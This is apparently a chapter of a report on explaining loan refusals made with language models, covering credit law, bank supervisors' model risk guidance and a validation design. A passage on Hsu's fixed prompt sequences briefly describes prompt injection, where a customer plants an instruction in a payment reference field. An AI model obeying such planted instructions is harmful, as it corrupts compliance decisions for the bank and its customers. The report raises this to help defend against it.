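The right to human review matters partly because neither kind of test shows whether a policy is reasonable. The reviewer should have the original records and any documents the applicant has added. A reviewer who sees only the model's recommendation and a fluent explanation may accept both too easily, as participants in loan experiments did.

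### Is the right to an explanation a fiction?

A broader criticism is that these laws give borrowers a right to an explanation that lenders can't provide. A bank that rents a language model doesn't know what procedure the model "actually applied". If the bank presents an estimate as the model's reasoning and nobody checks it, the borrower gets a plausible explanation that may be wrong, despite having a legal right to the real one.

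The criticism is right that prompt tests can't reveal the mechanism, and that enforcement is difficult because applicants can rarely detect a believable but false reason.

But the laws mostly don't require a lender to explain the model's mechanism. Regulation B requires the lender to state the factors behind a refusal, but expressly excuses it from explaining how they worked. The Court of Justice rejected the algorithm as an explanation and suggested explaining how different data would have affected the result, which a bank can measure without examining the model's internals. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender can support these claims with a good trace and enough runs, as long as it claims no more in the letter than the tests found.

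A lender shouldn't use a model to decide on loans if the tests can't identify the principal reasons for its refusals. The 2022 circular has since been withdrawn, but its reasoning still supports this conclusion. The lender doesn't need a language model to apply a rule like the one in the loan prompt. A few lines of ordinary software can check whether an applicant has missed a payment in the past six months, refuse her if she has, and record exactly why. The language model can then put that reason into a readable letter, and an employee can check the letter against the record.

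## What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank controls the system that produces all its refusals, a broader question than whether one applicant's refusal letter is sound. Banks show this control through model risk management, their procedures for documenting, testing and controlling the models they rely on. Most of these procedures assume that somebody at the bank can explain what a model does.

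### Why validation depends on explanation

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with the two other federal banking agencies, describes three components of validation:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose.
- **Outcomes analysis:** how the model's outputs compare with what later happened.
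- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

The agencies also expect "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough standing to get it changed.

A validator can't rely on outcomes alone to assess a lending model. Defaults can take years, and refused applicants never get the loan, so nobody finds out whether they would have repaid it. The validator therefore has to judge whether the model refuses people for sensible reasons. She can read the points a scorecard gives each factor. If the lender rents a language model instead, she can read the lender's policy in the system prompt, but that shows only what the lender asked the model to do.

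### The Financial Stability Institute's review

In a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidelines on model risk. Two are from the United States, and the others are from Canada (a draft), Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Only a couple mention explainability explicitly, but the rest imply it, for example by requiring boards to understand models well enough to challenge them and documentation to cover a model's logic and limitations.

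Most of these guidelines also require more work for riskier models, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, explanation therefore matters most for the models that are hardest to explain.

The guidelines differ on models from outside suppliers. The American guidance of 2011 suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the outputs) and on comparisons with other models. Japan accepts validation based on the best available information. The Emirates' central bank requires firms to treat third-party models they don't fully understand as unfit for purpose, which, taken literally, would rule out every rented language model. The American approach is the closest to prompt impact analysis, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since rescinded both of the American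 documents in the review in its *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026).

Besides unfaithful explanations and the lack of an agreed measure of correctness, the paper lists two limits of explanation methods that matter to a validator. One is instability, where a small change in the input produces a very different explanation. The paper cites research that found this problem worse in methods that alter the input than in methods that use gradients, and a bank with black-box access can use only methods that alter the input. The other is failure to generalise, where an explanation that fits one application may be wrong for the wider population, so a validator can't approve a system based on a few well-explained cases.

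These limits come from earlier research, mostly on conventional machine learning, and the paper contains no new tests. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that banks may never learn what data a language model's provider used to train it, which may confine such models to low-risk activities. They also find it unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. For a language model, edits to the system prompt should count, since a single sentence can change who gets a loan.

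### Accepting less explanation for better performance

Their most important proposal is to let firms use some complex models that fall short of the usual standard of explanation. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and fall short of the standard only to a limited extent. The firm would also need safeguards such as frequent repeatability tests, monitoring, human oversight and circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. Where banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict complex models to certain exposures or set a stricter minimum for the calculated amount.

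The case for this is that a ban could make customers worse off. A model that predicts default more accurately might approve reliable borrowers whom a scorecard would reject, and a rule requiring full explanation would deny them those loans.

But a language model that refuses loans would struggle to meet the conditions. A clear advantage is hard to prove because the bank can't directly observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. The small open models that AlMarri and colleagues tested predicted loan repayment poorly, though larger models may do better. The bank would also find it hard to describe the explainability gap as limited when it knows neither the model's training data nor its mechanism. Even with a supervisor's waiver, an American lender must still give the applicant accurate reasons. The proposal fits internal uses better, such as a model that picks out accounts for staff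 to review.

Insurance supervisors published similar guidance in July 2025. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could allow complex AI systems only if they are used with tools such as Shapley values or LIME. It recognises that these tools have limits, and advises insurers to consider a simpler model when the risks are high or the tools are inadequate. If neither option gives enough explanation, insurers should add and document other controls, such as human oversight.

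The association's sample explanation for customers attributes 40 per cent of the impact on a car insurance premium to driving history, 30 per cent to vehicle type and 20 per cent to location. A driver could easily think that a clean record would cut her premium by 40 per cent, but Shapley values can't establish that. Requiring a tool doesn't ensure that its scores are stable or that customers understand them. A supervisor should also ask to see reruns of the model that confirm the main reasons.

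### What the 2026 American guidance leaves out

SR 26-2, the American agencies' guidance of 17 April 2026, replaced the guidance that had shaped banks' validation work since 2011. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell interprets this to mean that generative models remain subject to the general expectations for banks. Consumer protection law still applies, including the rules on refusal notices.

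SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, so being outside its scope matters less than it might seem. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor control of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

When a lender divides the work between different kinds of software, the exclusion leaves only some of it within the guidance. The guidance covers a conventional model that estimates the chance of default, but not a language model that writes the letter. It also doesn't cover a simple program that refuses anyone with a recent missed payment, because the agencies exclude rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. A validator who wants to know whether customers receive accurate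 reasons still has to test the whole process.

For models within its scope, SR 26-2 says that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. It also expects banks to validate vendor models and monitor their results, even when vendors withhold code, data or methods. A bank could sensibly apply both ideas to a language model it rents from a vendor.

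### What examiners look for instead

The agencies announced in April that they would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative systems. Examiners at the Federal Reserve and the OCC didn't wait for the answers and had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, according to a June Reuters report, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (CNA). By October, they were asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to another Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

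On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic systems. It uses the federal government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are to judge a system by the consequences of its failure or misuse rather than by its sophistication.

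According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), one factor in the OCC's illustrative risk rating is explainability, meaning whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal obligations such as adverse action notices. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting and customer messages that an agent initiates in the second.

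A lender could misread this test. A trace would link the rationale in the model's draft letter to the decision, but that rationale may leave out an important influence. An examiner should therefore ask whether the decision changed when the bank changed the stated factor and reran the case.

According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework also mentions records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. About a third of banks in Risk.net's survey kept no logs, so they could not have produced such records. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that a single validation may be insufficient if outputs vary randomly, or if prompts or the vendor's model change.

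### Securities supervisors and Singapore

Securities supervisors have taken a similar non-binding approach. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), the toolkit covers generative and agentic AI and offers sample questions on governance, outside suppliers, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting. It would be relevant to a bank's messages to investors but not to its loan refusals.

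Singapore has gone further, though its guidelines aren't in force yet. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Institutions must have their oversight and risk assessments in place from 7 October 2027 and meet the remaining expectations by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* lists transparency and explainability among the expectations due by the 2028 deadline.

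The guidelines hold a bank accountable for the third-party AI it uses. The bank should consider how explainable a tool is before adopting it, and apply stricter controls to AI used for credit decisions than to AI used for drafting emails, as The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports. If the bank can't bring the risk of a supplier's AI within its own limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service.

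### Hsu's alternative

Hsu, who led the OCC until February 2025, argued later that year that supervisors were asking the wrong question about generative AI and should ask whether a bank can observe enough of the whole system to diagnose a failure and fix it. He calls this actionability. In his view, supervisors value explanation because it helps a bank repair failures. When a conventional risk model fails, staff can trace the error to a component, such as an incorrect trading position, and correct it. Nobody can yet do this with the internal workings of a language model, and Hsu cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that reliable tools for it were about five years away.

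His main example is an investigation into possible money laundering. Instead of asking a model whether a transaction is suspicious, compliance staff write a fixed sequence of ten prompts:

1. Tell the model to act as an investigator, and list the regulations and bank policies it must follow and cite.
2. Upload the transaction and have the model summarise it in the bank's format.
3. Mark each item on a list of warning signs true or false, and check sanctions lists and negative news reports.
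4. Give a risk score from 0 to 100, with the five main drivers and their percentage weights.
5. Look up linked customers and devices, and summarise unusual patterns.
6. Rank possible explanations, innocent or criminal, and cite the warning signs that support each.
7. List any missing customer information that could materially affect the decision.
8. Write a chronological account of the case, with an analysis of alternative scenarios for certain risk scores.
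9. Check that the account has the required elements and date format and omits personal identifiers.
10. Recommend filing a suspicious activity report, not filing one or escalating the case, and link the reasons to the data and regulations.

Staff can check the output of each step and revise the prompt that caused a problem. Suppose the customer deposited $900 in cash but step 2 records $9,000. That is just below the $10,000 threshold for the cash transaction reports American banks must file, so step 3 marks a warning sign as true and step 10 recommends a report. A reviewer can work back through the trace, compare each amount with the bank's record and find the error in step 2. The bank can then have ordinary software copy the amount, without needing to know why the model added a zero.

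Other steps are harder to check. No record contains the correct risk score, and the percentage weights in step 4 are the model's stated reasons, which may not match what determined the score. Step 9 checks the account's form and contents but doesn't compare it with the original transaction, so the false $9,000 would pass. Even if each step were right 98 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of cases would contain at least one mistake, assuming mistakes were independent.

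Hsu concedes that these techniques have other weaknesses besides unfaithful written-out reasoning. Fixed sequences can become brittle at scale, and they are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in the data acts as an instruction to the model. A customer could try this by writing an instruction in a payment's reference field. When several AI agents work together, their traces can be incomplete and hard to manage, and one agent's problems can carry over into another's work. Hsu still considers building on these techniques more practical than waiting for researchers to explain the models' internals.

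### Finding a fault and explaining a refusal

We can't tell from Hsu's example whether his approach would satisfy a refused borrower. The example involves a suspicious activity report, which American law forbids a bank to disclose to the customer it concerns, whereas a lender must tell a borrower why it refused her.

The most obvious difficulty is a refusal in which nothing went wrong. Suppose one prompt extracts the applicant's payment history, a second compares it with the lender's rule and a third makes the decision. If she missed a payment, the rule requires refusal and every step worked, a search for a faulty step will find nothing, but the lender still owes her the reason.

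Even when there is a fault, the lender can't give the location of the error as its reason. The applicant needs to know which fact counted against her, such as somebody else's missed payment that the lender recorded as hers. "Our data extraction step failed" doesn't tell her that, and fixing the prompt helps only later applicants.

Hsu's approach also depends on someone noticing the failure. A reliable borrower who is refused for a plausible reason may go to another lender, and the bank will never learn that she would have repaid. Racial disparities are even harder to notice, because each refusal can look reasonable on its own. Bowen and colleagues had to send matched applications to find such a disparity, and no single trace would have revealed it.

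Dividing the task into several prompts makes impact analysis easier. An analyst can change "missed payment: true" to "false" before the third prompt and rerun only that step. But if the third prompt also includes the original account history, the model may find the missed payment there and refuse credit anyway. The analyst would then have to change the history too. A design that is easier to explain gives the third prompt only the facts that earlier steps have extracted and staff or software have checked.

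Hsu's test is therefore better for managing errors than for explaining refusals. The OCC's framework covers both needs, since it mentions records for reconstruction and a rationale good enough for a refusal notice.

### What belongs in the validation file

A validation file holds the evidence for letting a bank use a model, along with the conditions and known weaknesses. SR 26-2 doesn't apply to language models, but its components of validation still give a lender a workable outline:

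| Part of the file | What tracing contributes | What impact analysis contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Prompt template, policy edition, model version and settings | A list of the facts and rules to test |
| Soundness | Real prompts from which to draw a sample | Whether each fact and rule affects decisions as the policy intends |
| Reasons given to customers | The model's draft, staff edits and the final letter | Whether changing a stated reason changes the decision |
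| Outcomes | Links from decisions to repayments, complaints and corrections | Whether correcting a known error would have changed the decision |
| Monitoring | The date of each recorded change to the prompt or model | Results for a fixed set of cases before and after the change |
| Limits | Missing fields and deleted customer text | Numbers of runs, untested combinations and uncertain effects |

The validator should choose the sample herself, because developers may unintentionally pick cases that their prompt handles well. She could draw from the traces 100 applications that the policy clearly requires the lender to refuse and 100 for which it leaves the decision open. Running each application 20 times in each of three versions (as sent, with the main adverse fact replaced, and with the most relevant rule removed) would take 12,000 calls. She should set the acceptable error rate before she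 sees the results.

In the running example, she would find that the model, given the full prompt, refuses the applicant in only 92 of 100 runs, although the lender's rule requires refusal after a recent missed payment. Eight in every hundred identical applicants therefore get a loan that the policy forbids. The letter to a refused applicant doesn't reveal this problem, even though it can truthfully give the missed payment as the reason.

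Effective challenge would then mean asking why the lender uses a language model for this decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Here, a simple program would apply the rule every time. If the lender says it needs the language model for cases the rule doesn't settle, the validator can limit approval to those cases and ask for evidence that the model handles them better than a conventional credit model.
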